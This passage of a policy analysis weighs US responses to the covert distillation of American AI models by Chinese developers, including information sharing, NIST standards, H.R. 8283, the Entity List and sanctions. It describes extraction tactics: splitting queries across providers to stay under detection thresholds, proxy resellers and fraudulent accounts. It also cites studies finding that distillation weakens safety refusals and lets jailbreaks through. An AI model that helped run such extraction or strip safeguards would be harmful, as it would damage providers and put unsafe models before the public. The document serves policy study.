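A provider may not see all the traffic to its own model. CNAS gives the example of a campaign that queries OpenAI's GPT-5.5 through OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon at once. Amazon promises cloud customers not to pass their inputs or the model's outputs to the model's developer. Routing services such as OpenRouter, which forward requests to many different models, hold data that could identify the customer but have no obligation to share it.

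If each of five companies investigates only after 10 million suspicious exchanges, a distiller can collect 8 million from each, or 40 million in total, without triggering an investigation. The companies would notice this if they pooled their counts.

Existing law is part of the reason US AI companies don't share more information with each other. Toner told the Senate that they already share some under a 2015 cybersecurity statute, but that their lawyers advise them to limit it for fear of antitrust claims. CNAS identifies a second obstacle, the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what a provider may disclose about its customers. Its exceptions may cover signs of distillation, but this is unsettled. Official guidance could resolve much of this without any rule on distillation itself. In *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*, O'Brien reports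 that Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, also thinks the government could help the companies coordinate.

But sharing makes mistakes more harmful. A business that Anthropic wrongly bans can move to OpenAI, unless OpenAI acts on the same list. Competitors who jointly refuse a customer rightly draw antitrust scrutiny. In a presentation on the law of distillation, Guan says it is unclear when restrictive terms stop being legitimate self-help and become unlawful exclusion. CNAS suggests that companies exchange hashes of suspicious prompts, which are short codes that match when the prompts match but do not reveal the text. Hashes would protect customers' privacy, but they would not help an honest customer whose prompts happened to match.

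IAPS points out that cooperation between providers also has a limit, because proxy resellers earn more by selling more access and so have no reason to join in. Stopping them requires a court or a government, so this part of the coordination problem does support public enforcement.

### Whether distilled models are more dangerous

Harm to outsiders is a better reason for public action than harm to providers. Anthropic warns that a distilled model may lose the safeguards of the original. A distiller who wants coding skill collects answers to coding questions, which contain few examples of Claude refusing dangerous requests.

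Several experiments support the warning. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that student models which had already learned to refuse harmful requests complied with more of them after distillation on harmless tasks. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) found that a medical model also became less safe after training only on a teacher's harmless answers. Training students on the teacher's refusals may not preserve safety either. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used 28,190 refusals written by OpenAI's o1-mini. Jailbreaks succeeded against o1-mini only 3.1 per cent of the time, but its small weaknesses became notable failures in the students.

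None of this is specific to covert distillation. A student model can stop refusing harmful requests even if the teacher's owner permitted the distillation, and earlier research found similar damage after ordinary training on harmless material that people had selected. A developer has to add and test safeguards whether or not it distils. If the danger is an unsafe model, a rule requiring testing before release would address it more directly, and would also cover models that were not distilled from Claude or ChatGPT.

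Developers accused of extraction sometimes take safety measures too. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training data before releasing the weights. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, a real sacrifice for a company that competes on ability. But the previous model had scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement. Somebody who downloads the weights could also try to train the missing skill back in.

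The evidence on whether distillation spreads dangerous skills is mixed too. British and US government testers found that the earlier Kimi K3 trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on cyber exploits (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. Distillation may pass on little hacking skill because providers refuse many hacking requests, which leaves a distiller with little material on the subject. The British institute nevertheless warned that open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", and that risk exists however the models were trained.

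### Military use

Chinese military researchers have used the output of American models to train their own. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, carried by MyJoyOnline, describes a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing that wanted help with sensitive source code but could not trust an outside model with classified work. Its researchers had GPT-3.5 summarise software code and used the summaries to train a domestic model that could run entirely inside military networks. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a model that monitors social media.

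These were old or small models doing modest jobs. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute that supplied some of the papers, points out that Chinese journals publish such work one to two years late, so current projects are probably more advanced. But Cheung also says in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (2026) that most of the public-security research appears to distil Chinese models, and calls the role of Western models in China's AI industry "not decisive".

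A rule aimed at huge extraction campaigns would probably miss this kind of work, because a specialised model needs little data. In one civilian project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). One person could collect 5,000 answers without a network of fake accounts. A military laboratory can also avoid the American API by building on a model that is free to download. In 2024, Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* reported that institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army had built a tool on Llama, which Meta had released for anyone to download.

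The stronger security argument concerns the military use of China's commercial models. Just Security cites dozens of military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. If extraction improves DeepSeek's models, it probably improves those systems too, though by how much is unknown.

### Acting before anyone has measured the effect

Training a Chinese company's model with and without the distilled data would show how much distillation helps, but CNAS explains that outsiders can't do this. They have neither the original model nor its training data, the distilled text is spread across several providers, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't answer the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in coding and science than in abstract puzzles, which could mean that coding and science skills are easier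 to distil or that Chinese developers put their limited computing power into skills that sell.

CNAS concludes that policymakers "cannot wait for complete information". Sokhansanj argues that the government should study the question before it does anything drastic. He suggests that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, investigate whether distillation improves dangerous capabilities, whether it removes safeguards, and whether open-weight models that anyone can already download would help an attacker just as much.

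These positions differ mainly on sanctions. CAISI could investigate Sokhansanj's questions on smaller models without repeating a full training run, while the government removes obstacles to companies sharing information. On sanctions, CNAS thinks delay would be the worse mistake, because each generation of models that Chinese firms distil gives them gains that the US cannot reverse. That argument would be persuasive if the gains were large. But sanctions can also do lasting damage, and Just Security, which supports them, warns that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

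### Whether free-riding reduces investment

US developers spend billions on computing power and hope to recover the money from subscriptions and API fees. IAPS cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI and Anthropic have together spent over $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024. The argument is that developers will find it harder to pay for the next model if a rival can copy the results cheaply and give them away.

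Whether a public rule is justified depends on how long a developer stays ahead. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and earns $500 million a month above its running costs until a cheap rival matches it. Just Security puts the average American lead since 2023 at roughly seven months. With a seven-month lead, the model earns $3.5 billion and recovers its development cost. If distillation cut the lead to five months, the model would earn $2.5 billion and lose money. Real customers don't all leave at once, so the effect would be more gradual. Lawmakers should still ask how many months distillation saves a rival and whether providers would invest less as a result. Showing that somebody else benefited from the investment isn't enough, because most research benefits others.

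Providers have benefited in this way themselves. Sokhansanj points out that they drew on open-source software, published research and "the commons of human knowledge", and that they improve their models with users' data. Just Security counters that Chinese firms used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, that copyright owners can sue American companies in American courts, and that the government has a security interest regardless of how the providers behaved.

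A provider's own scraping of websites is a weak objection to a rule against fraud, since it does not entitle anyone to use stolen credentials. It is a much stronger objection to a rule against learning from outputs, because the provider's complaint is then that somebody built on its work without permission. Patent law does let inventors stop others from building on their work in some cases, but it makes them publish the invention and ends their protection after a fixed term. Providers that want similar protection for a model's abilities have not offered to publish how they trained it.

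### Whether providers should just protect themselves

Providers control the servers, write the software and see the traffic, so they can stop extraction sooner than any public authority. They also decide how much risk to accept when they make sign-up easy. Taxpayers might reasonably question whether they should pay to protect some of the world's most valuable companies from their own customers.

Anthropic's October results make this objection stronger than it was in February. But self-protection and public enforcement usually go together. Card fraud, for example, is a crime even though banks guard against it. Providers also have the weak incentives that Anthropic acknowledges.

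However, providers may spend less on defences once the government promises to punish distillers. Lawmakers could avoid this by helping only providers that had taken reasonable precautions, much as trade-secret law does. IAPS wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop minimum defensive standards, mainly for smaller providers and cloud platforms that lack expertise. These would help stop distillers from moving to the weakest provider, though complying might be expensive for a start-up.

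### Whether a rule would protect the market leaders

David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, backed OpenAI's charge against DeepSeek, but he is also wary of the leading closed labs' motives. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that he wrote in July that these labs, "already a duopoly" by revenue, want the government to eliminate their open-source competition. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Chan says the administration seems more afraid of "a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

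A rule could hurt smaller companies by stopping them from training on the outputs of leading models, or by taking away the Chinese open-weight models they already use. The Next Web reports that nearly 200 US start-ups wrote to the administration warning that a ban on Chinese open models would kill hundreds of start-ups and leave the market to Anthropic and OpenAI. Larger companies would be affected too. Lambert says in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese ones.

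Lambert also doubts that the burden would fall on the right people. He expects Chinese firms to go on abusing APIs even if the US outlaws it, just as some of their image and video models use copyrighted material that no American company would risk using. American academics and small firms would obey the rule or avoid anything that might break it. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, supports sanctions for industrial-scale fraud, but thinks that stopping distillation altogether would protect "two or three frontier labs" at everyone else's expense.

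This objection is very strong against a ban on distillation but fairly weak against a rule on fraudulent access, because an honest start-up has no need for thousands of false identities. The risk is that lawmakers start with a rule on fraud and end up with something wider, such as the property right in outputs that Sokhansanj fears. Unlike a contract, that right would also bind a student who found Claude's answers on a public web page.

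Lambert relays another objection from the investor Kevin Xu, who suggests that distillation may keep Chinese developers dependent, and that without it they might learn the techniques they need to take the lead. But these firms already do serious research of their own, and it would be odd to leave fraud unpunished in the hope of discouraging them from doing more.

### How far to discount interested witnesses

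The companies that give the fullest accounts of extraction would also gain from a rule. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. AsiaOne reports that two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this. All three spoke anonymously, and both sides have an obvious reason to hold their view.

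Opponents of regulation have interests too. More than 200 organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that warns against confusing distillation with misappropriation. The signatories include Nvidia, which sells chips to many developers, and cloud companies that host Chinese models. Lambert builds open models partly through distillation. The critics may still be right, but lawmakers shouldn't treat them as neutral while discounting everything Anthropic says.

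Evidence that does not depend on Anthropic's logs helps a little. Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. These documents show that Chinese developers use American outputs widely, which is not in itself illegal, but they are much less useful for showing who ran the fraudulent accounts. Toner suggests that the FBI and the intelligence agencies look for internal emails and plans, which could confirm the companies' accusations or undermine them. A government should have such records before it imposes severe penalties.

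### Supporting the companies or replacing them

Most experts on both sides, including Toner and Sokhansanj, agree that government should support companies. Toner wants antitrust guidance and closer cooperation between government and companies, but opposes measures that focus only on distillation, partly because they could divert effort from threats such as Chinese use of American AI for cyberattacks. The existing evidence is enough to justify government support, because even someone who doubts distillation's effects can agree that companies should be able to share information about fake accounts.

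IAPS, CNAS, Just Security and Fedasiuk want the government to impose penalties. Providers could still write terms and close accounts, so the penalties would add to private enforcement without replacing it. The White House seems to be moving the same way, since it backs open-weight models while accusing Moonshot of copying (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). OpenAI and Google signed the open letter in favour of "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful extraction. Anthropic did not sign. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models*, it opposes a blanket ban on open-weight models but favours policies to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models.

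In 2025, Jensen went further and recommended that Congress criminalise intentional distillation that violates terms of service. Companies would still write the rules that public prosecutors enforced. Given Anthropic's current usage policy, a university group that trained a spam filter on Claude's answers without permission might then be committing a crime. This is probably the worst combination, because it would give a private contract the force of criminal law without any public decision about what the contract should forbid.

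A rule that replaced the providers' terms would let a public body decide who may distil, even against a provider's wishes. Cheung describes a proposal by Han Shuo, a scholar at Xiangtan University in China, for Beijing to create a compulsory licence that would let Chinese developers distil foreign models for a set fee, even if the foreign companies objected. The US is unlikely to accept that, but an American rule could also override private terms, for example by protecting academic distillation that a provider forbids. The best argument for replacing company enforcement may therefore come from people who worry about the companies' power. Deterrence and national security can justify public penalties, but neither requires the government to take over the rest of enforcement.

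## Choosing among the public measures

Public measures against extraction campaigns range from a shared warning about a suspicious server to sanctions that freeze a developer's assets. The US government could use most of them under existing laws. By early December 2026, it appeared to have used only the mildest ones against distillation, while threatening to use the harshest.

### Sharing information

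On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued NSTM-4, a memorandum signed by Kratsios. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the memorandum commits the administration to telling US AI companies about large-scale distillation attempts, including the methods and actors involved. The administration also promises to help companies coordinate, work with them on best practices, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

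None of this binds a private company or penalises a distiller. Officials can issue a warning whenever they think it would help, without meeting any formal standard of proof. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI is the sort of warning promised in NSTM-4, and its muddled dates show that a warning may get little checking. A mistaken warning does little harm unless a provider closes accounts because of it. In June a presidential memo directed senior officials, including the defence secretary and the head of the NSA, to work with companies to protect models from theft and copying, according to Government Executive (2026).

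Companies have more trouble sharing information with each other. Their main legal protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which Toner mentioned to the Senate. It allows them to exchange "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of a server that attackers use, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". That phrase should override the Stored Communications Act, and a separate clause exempts these exchanges from antitrust law.

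The Act fits some kinds of distillation better than others. It covers threats to the security of a computer system or the information on it, but excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. Details of stolen API keys probably qualify, while details of a customer who pays under its own name and trains a rival model on the answers probably don't. The Act also doesn't protect boycotts or the exchange of customer lists, so two providers can share information about a relay server but can't safely agree to refuse the same customer.

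The Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Congress had let it lapse a year earlier and took about six weeks to revive it, so a company should confirm that the Act is in force before relying on it for anything shared after September 2026. Information shared before an expiry stays protected. After a lapse, sharing is still legal if it complies with ordinary antitrust and privacy law. According to Just Security, narrow exchanges of security information would probably comply with antitrust law, but each needs its own analysis, which makes company lawyers cautious.

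The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could remove much of that caution without action by Congress. In 2014 they said in a joint statement that antitrust law should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". The Law Reform Institute, one of whose staff wrote the Just Security article, has asked the two agencies for similar guidance on distillation. A few pages of guidance would probably do more to help companies share information than anything in NSTM-4.

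### Voluntary standards from NIST

Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, have proposed the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). NIST could write the standards without proving wrongdoing by anyone, though its director could also designate particular people or organisations as "entities of concern".

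NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open-model developers depend on. This definition could be the most useful part of the bill. NIST usually publishes drafts and invites comments, so academics and small developers could object before a bad definition spread into contracts and statutes. The agencies' advice to alter the answers sent to suspected distillers would also have benefited from public comment. NIST could also ask providers to report how many honest customers their filters block, and what kind of attacker they assumed when they tested a defence.

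The standards would be voluntary, and a provider that needs distillers' money has little reason to follow them. But large customers could require compliance in their contracts, and a provider that followed a published standard could more easily show a court that it had taken reasonable measures to protect its secrets.

Harrigan told Johnson that foreign rivals can "distill and steal" for 5 to 10 per cent of what US companies spend. This probably overstates how much other spending distillation can replace. The Business Times reports that people familiar with Moonshot told Reuters the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power. Moonshot would not expect losing chips to slow it so much if it could get most of its progress from Claude's answers.

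The bill became public on 22 October 2026 and will have to be reintroduced if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. NIST could begin similar work without the bill, since NSTM-4 already promises best practices.

### Making sellers identify their customers

Identity checks would become a public measure if the law required them, but no federal law now appears to require companies that sell model access through an API to identify their customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report some large training runs, but the Biden administration left office without finishing the rule. The proposal dealt with rented computing power, so it would not have covered most companies that only buy a model's answers.

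A new export rule gets closer for data centres. Since 19 November 2026, it has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is there, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In practice, an operator has to know who owns its customers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it issued the rule to stop firms getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries.

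The government needs no evidence of distillation to apply this rule, only evidence of where the customer or its parent has its headquarters. One of Reuters's sources thought the rule could delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. If so, it may slow the accused firms more than most of the proposed penalties for distillation. But it applies to every Chinese company, whether or not it distils, so it gives none of them a reason not to distil Claude. It may even make distillation more attractive by making chips scarcer, since Lambert describes distillation as a way round a chip shortage.

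Under a duty for API sellers, a legislature or agency would tell sellers whom to check and what records to keep, and a regulator would fine those that didn't comply. The sellers would be American companies, so American courts could easily enforce the duty against them. That is a big advantage over any measure aimed at a developer in Beijing.

Lawmakers would probably want to exempt small customers, but judging by the published counts, this would be difficult. The Alibaba campaign described in Anthropic's June letter averaged about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day. Some accounts must have been much busier than others, and many were probably banned quickly. Even if the average account lasted a week, it would have sent about 165 requests a day, which a programmer with a coding tool can easily match. A threshold high enough to spare ordinary programmers would therefore have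 missed much of the campaign. Sellers could instead check accounts that share payment details or network addresses, but then the law would depend on the same pattern detection that companies use now.

The market in resold access is also large. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* summarises an April report by the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The committee's investigators examined open-source software that intercepts requests and sends them on through other accounts. Developers had copied and modified two of these programs about 11,000 times. On the Chinese shopping site Taobao, top listings for Claude access showed 50,000 transactions, at a fraction of Anthropic's official price.

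An American identity law would make accounts more expensive for those vendors to obtain, even though it would not bind them. They could still use stolen keys or pay real people to pass the checks. The law would also place a considerable burden on everyone else, since honest customers would have to hand over identity documents to try a product and small sellers would have to store those documents safely. A reasonable compromise would apply the law first to resellers and routing services, which handle other people's traffic and have the least reason to ask where it comes from.

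### Prosecuting people under the CFAA

The Justice Department can already prosecute distillers who use stolen keys or get back in under false names after a clear ban. A conviction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act can bring up to five years in prison when the defendant acted for commercial advantage. But in 2022 the department told prosecutors not to charge people merely for breaking a website's terms of service, so a customer who distils under its own name probably faces little risk of prosecution under this law.

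Prosecutors have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a named person or company committed the crime. They would need the provider's logs and probably testimony from its engineers, whom the defence could cross-examine. With search warrants, they can also get emails and bank records that a provider can't, which could help show who was paying a proxy reseller and what that customer wanted.

No prosecution for distillation appears to have become public by early December 2026. The House committee recommended legislation to increase civil and criminal penalties for this kind of conduct, but longer sentences are unlikely to change much while nobody faces charges. An indictment would be useful even if the defendant never came to court, because it would set out dates, accounts and names that other people could check, which the government has not yet done.

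### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

The most ambitious proposal in Congress is H.R. 8283, which Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced on 15 April 2026. It would require the executive branch to identify foreign firms that carry out a "model extraction attack", to publish their names and to consider penalties, but it would not make distillation a crime. The bill's definition of such an attack includes some violations of terms of service.

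As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) would give the government 180 days to identify the attackers and the foreign businesses that supply them with accounts. The government would also have to assess the attackers' methods, any help they get from foreign governments, and the economic and security consequences of the attacks. Within 210 days of enactment, it would report to Congress and publish best practices, and it would then update Congress each year for three years. The Commerce Department would also set up a confidential channel for providers to report attacks voluntarily.

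A public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" would name individuals as well as companies. The bill would not automatically penalize those listed, but banks, investors and cloud companies would probably treat a listed firm as a risk. Under the bill, a company would not count as an account supplier just because it helps people in places like China get around censorship and reach the open internet.

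Just Security argues that this process would give the public a better record than sanctions usually do, because officials often base sanctions on classified files. That would improve on the September advisory. But the bill as introduced sets no standard of proof for the list, and gives a listed person no notice, hearing or way to get off it. Officials also could not publish a provider's confidential information without the provider's express permission, so a provider could supply the main evidence against a competitor and keep it from the public.

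何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports a similar concern that the list may rely on AI companies' disclosures without independent verification. The suggested remedy is a public summary of the evidence for each accusation. This seems like the minimum, since officials can explain how they linked the requests to the firm without revealing account names or detection methods.

The bill would also require the committee that manages the Entity List to vote within 210 days of enactment, but only on firms identified through the routine assessments that follow the initial one. Read literally, this would cover attacks in the month or so after the first assessment and leave out the campaigns that prompted the bill. The President could still freeze the assets of firms identified in the initial or later assessments. Just Security and IAPS both describe the vote as covering identified firms generally,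 which is probably what the sponsors meant, but Congress should fix the wording.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0 after a session on 22 April. In a follow-up memo, IAPS reports that the committee moved responsibility for the assessment from the State Department to Commerce. IAPS supports the bill but points out that it does not address the antitrust problem and has no express provision for agencies to share what companies tell them. IAPS also wants to bar federal agencies from using models made by the listed firms, with exemptions for research and national security.

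H.R. 8283 still needs to pass the full House and the Senate and be signed by the President. Just Security wrote in the spring that it was one of several export-control bills that Congress might attach to this year's defence authorisation bill. Neither Just Security nor IAPS mentions a Senate version. On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to pass it. H.R. 8283 will expire with this Congress in January, so the final text of the defence bill for fiscal 2027 is the place to check whether it was included. Even if the President signed H.R. 8283 on the last day of 2026, the first assessment would not be due until 29 June 2027, whereas the campaigns against Claude that Anthropic has made public mostly lasted weeks.

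### The Entity List

The Commerce Department can act against a distiller without H.R. 8283. It can put a foreign company on the Entity List if officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury decide by majority vote that there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" (quoted by IAPS) that the company is acting against US security or foreign policy interests. They do not have to warn the company first, and they can remove it only by unanimous vote.

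Officials normally refuse licences to send a listed company anything covered by US export rules, including software, technology and advanced chips. The rules do not clearly cover a model's answers, because BIS has generally treated the use of software over the internet as a service rather than an export. So a listing could deprive Moonshot of American servers without making it illegal to sell Moonshot access to Claude. Americans could still download Moonshot's open-weight models, since the list mainly restricts what people send to the company.

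The standard of proof for a listing is much lower than in a criminal trial. On 23 November 2026, for example, BIS filed a rule adding the Singapore company Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule refers to a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips, but does not say that any of them had done so. If officials listed ten AI developers, each 70 per cent likely to have been involved in extraction, they should expect three of the listings to be mistakes.

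Subsidiaries are a weak point of the list. In September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, but it suspended the extension that November after a trade truce with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, a large group such as Alibaba could probably move some purchases to a subsidiary that BIS had not named. The vote in H.R. 8283 would also cover majority-owned affiliates, so the bill could close this gap for distillers even if the suspension continued.

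No company appears to be on the list for distillation as of early December. Megaspeed's case was about chips. Another listed company, Speedmatrix, reportedly operated Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre for Alibaba, one of the firms accused of distillation. The government has therefore acted against a supplier to Alibaba, but not over anything Alibaba allegedly took from Claude.

Listing would probably hurt less now than it would have in the spring, because the new data-centre rule already restricts much of the overseas computing power that a listed firm would lose. It would still be a better deterrent than the data-centre rule if officials made clear that a firm was listed for distillation and could get off the list by stopping.

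### The sanctions threatened in July

On 21 July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese developers that had built their models on "theft". Fedasiuk reports that Bessent also said the government was "finding watermarks" of American language models on many Chinese ones.

It is hard to know what he meant. He can't have meant Anthropic's watermark, which arrived only in August. He may have meant another provider's watermark, or just verbal habits, such as a Chinese model introducing itself as Claude. Those habits would be poor grounds for sanctions because a model can pick them up from the public web.

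The usual legal basis for sanctions would be the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). After declaring a national emergency, the President can freeze a foreign company's property in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with it. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. A 2015 executive order already allows the Treasury to sanction foreigners over major computer-enabled thefts of trade secrets, and H.R. 8283 would add a power specifically for distillation.

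Treasury sanctions would be a much heavier penalty than the Entity List. Just Security warns that they would affect payments, hosting and licensing, and would raise hard questions for American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. The Treasury could soften the effect by issuing general licences, which permit whole classes of dealings, or by giving companies time to switch to other models. It would need to work out these exceptions before the sanctions began, because otherwise the sanctions might first hurt American start-ups that had never distilled anything.

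Washington appears to have imposed no sanctions over distillation by early December, more than four months after Bessent threatened them. Just Security makes a reasonable case for letting the President choose whether to impose sanctions. The government could then offer to hold off if a firm closes its fraudulent accounts and makes verifiable commitments. But the offer only works if the firm believes the threat, and after this delay Moonshot and the others have some reason to think that Washington would rather keep its trade truce with Beijing.

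### Treating distillation as trade-secret theft

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 leaves the President much less choice. The government must name any foreign person or company that knowingly took part in a major theft of Americans' trade secrets, or profited from one, if the theft seriously threatens national security or economic stability. According to IAPS, the President must then impose at least five of twelve listed sanctions on a named organisation. The Act also covers those who gave significant support to the theft, so it could extend to proxy resellers.

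To use it against a distiller, officials would have to decide that the firm took a trade secret. IAPS suggests that a model's capabilities, taken together, may count as one, but acknowledges that this interpretation would be new. As in a private suit, the case would be stronger for Claude's encrypted reasoning than for its ordinary answers.

IAPS proposes to avoid the problem by amending H.R. 8283 so that any firm the government identified under the bill would count as having engaged in trade-secret theft. This would make the sanctions much easier to impose. But the bill can identify a foreign firm for breaking terms of service, so a breach of contract could count as theft without anyone showing that the information was secret. Providers could then cite an official finding when they asked American courts to read trade-secret law just as broadly.

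The Act's history also suggests that mandatory penalties don't guarantee action. An administration that does not want to punish a firm can avoid identifying it. President Biden signed the Act in January 2023, but the first designations came on 24 February 2026. They concerned a Russian broker that had bought hacking tools stolen from a US defence contractor. That was a far easier case than distillation because an insider had taken specific files. The government does not appear to have designated any distiller under the Act so far.

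### What each measure needs from the companies

The table compares the measures by what officials would have to prove and how much they would rely on providers. It includes the data-centre rule because that rule already affects the accused firms, though it is not about distillation itself.

| Measure | What officials must show | Position in early December 2026 | Need for company evidence | Effect on company enforcement |
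|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Nothing formal | Federal policy since April | High | Supports it |
| NIST standards | Nothing about any firm | Bill published in October | Moderate | Supports it |
| Identity duties for API sellers | That a seller failed to check customers | No federal duty apparent | Low | Replaces some company discretion |
| Data-centre chip rule | Where the customer or its parent is based | In force since 19 November | None | Separate from it |
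| CFAA prosecution | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt | No public distillation case apparent | High, but a court tests it | Adds a penalty |
| Public list under H.R. 8283 | No standard in the original bill | Approved in committee in April | High | Adds a penalty |
| Entity List | Reasonable cause, from specific facts | No distillation listing apparent | High, unless officials have their own | Adds a penalty |
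| IEEPA sanctions | Enough for an official record, often classified | Threatened in July | High, unless officials have their own | Adds a penalty |
| 2022 trade-secret Act | Knowing, significant theft of a trade secret | No use against distillers apparent | Very high | Adds a penalty |

Only identity duties would replace part of what companies now do, because a public body would decide which customers a seller must check. The seller would still carry out the checks and could usually still refuse any customer it chose. The other distillation measures either help companies enforce their own rules or punish people companies have helped identify.

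The heaviest penalties also get some of the weakest scrutiny. A reseller facing five years in prison could cross-examine Anthropic's engineers, while a developer facing a freeze on all its American assets might never see the evidence. If officials want to punish a distiller soon, the Entity List is probably the best choice, because it needs no new law or theory of trade secrets and has little effect on American users of open-weight models. Before listing anyone, officials should examine the provider's raw logs themselves, look for evidence from another source, and publish a summary of their findings.

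## Defining the prohibited conduct and protecting research

Any penalty for distillation needs a legal definition of what the distiller did wrong. The most detailed American draft definition appears to be in H.R. 8283, the House bill that would create a public list of attackers. The bill targets covert campaigns, but its wording could also cover a foreign university that trains a small model on Claude's answers.

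### What H.R. 8283 would prohibit

In the text that the U.S. House of Representatives published in April, a "model extraction attack" is "the unauthorized extracting of a closed-source AI model's capabilities" in order "to replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must also meet at least one of three conditions:

- It "circumvents technical, contractual, or other access controls", identity checks or geographic restrictions.
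- It uses "fraudulent, misrepresented, or unauthorized credentials".
- It violates terms of service that "specifically prohibit" using outputs to build or improve another AI model.

Parts of this definition are well drafted. The word "improve" covers a firm that uses Claude only to grade its own model's attempts. The definition also protects only closed models with American owners. Moonshot could therefore distil OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss-20b without committing an attack, even though the agencies' advisory counted doing so against the company.

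Officials could infer the purpose of the requests from their volume and timing, their focus on particular skills, the use of coordinated accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. Providers look for similar signs, and honest heavy users show some of them too.

The bill's penalties apply to "entities of concern", which must be foreign. The term covers companies from China and Russia, but also any foreign person who carries out a model extraction attack. A laboratory in Paris could therefore become an entity of concern just by breaking Anthropic's terms, while an American start-up could do the same without risking a penalty under the bill.

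The bill also does not define "United States person", the phrase it uses to decide who is foreign. In many sanctions regulations the term includes anyone in the country, while in some statutes it includes only citizens, permanent residents and American organisations. A Chinese doctoral student at an American university could be foreign under the narrower definition but not the broader one.

### Why private terms make a poor definition

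The main criticism of the bill is that it relies on contracts the providers write. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado supports the bill but objects that terms of service vary between companies, change often, and forbid many activities that pose little or no security risk.

Suppose the university group that trains a spam filter is in Toronto and pays for the answers under its own name. The group has carried out a model extraction attack if the answers came from Claude but not if they came from OpenAI, even though the filter is equally harmless, because Anthropic's policy forbids this use and OpenAI's API contract does not.

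The terms also change over time. OpenAI spelled out the exceptions in its 2023 business terms, but the same clause of its current agreement refers to them only as a "Permitted Exception." An earlier version of Anthropic's consumer terms banned building competing products but did not mention resale in that clause, and a later version added it. Under H.R. 8283, edits like these could change who risks federal sanctions without a vote in Congress.

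The bill also excludes any training that the model's owner has authorised. A provider could therefore license one foreign developer and report another for identical conduct, or offer a licence to a firm it was threatening to report. Nothing suggests that any provider plans to do this, but Congress has no good reason to give companies that leverage.

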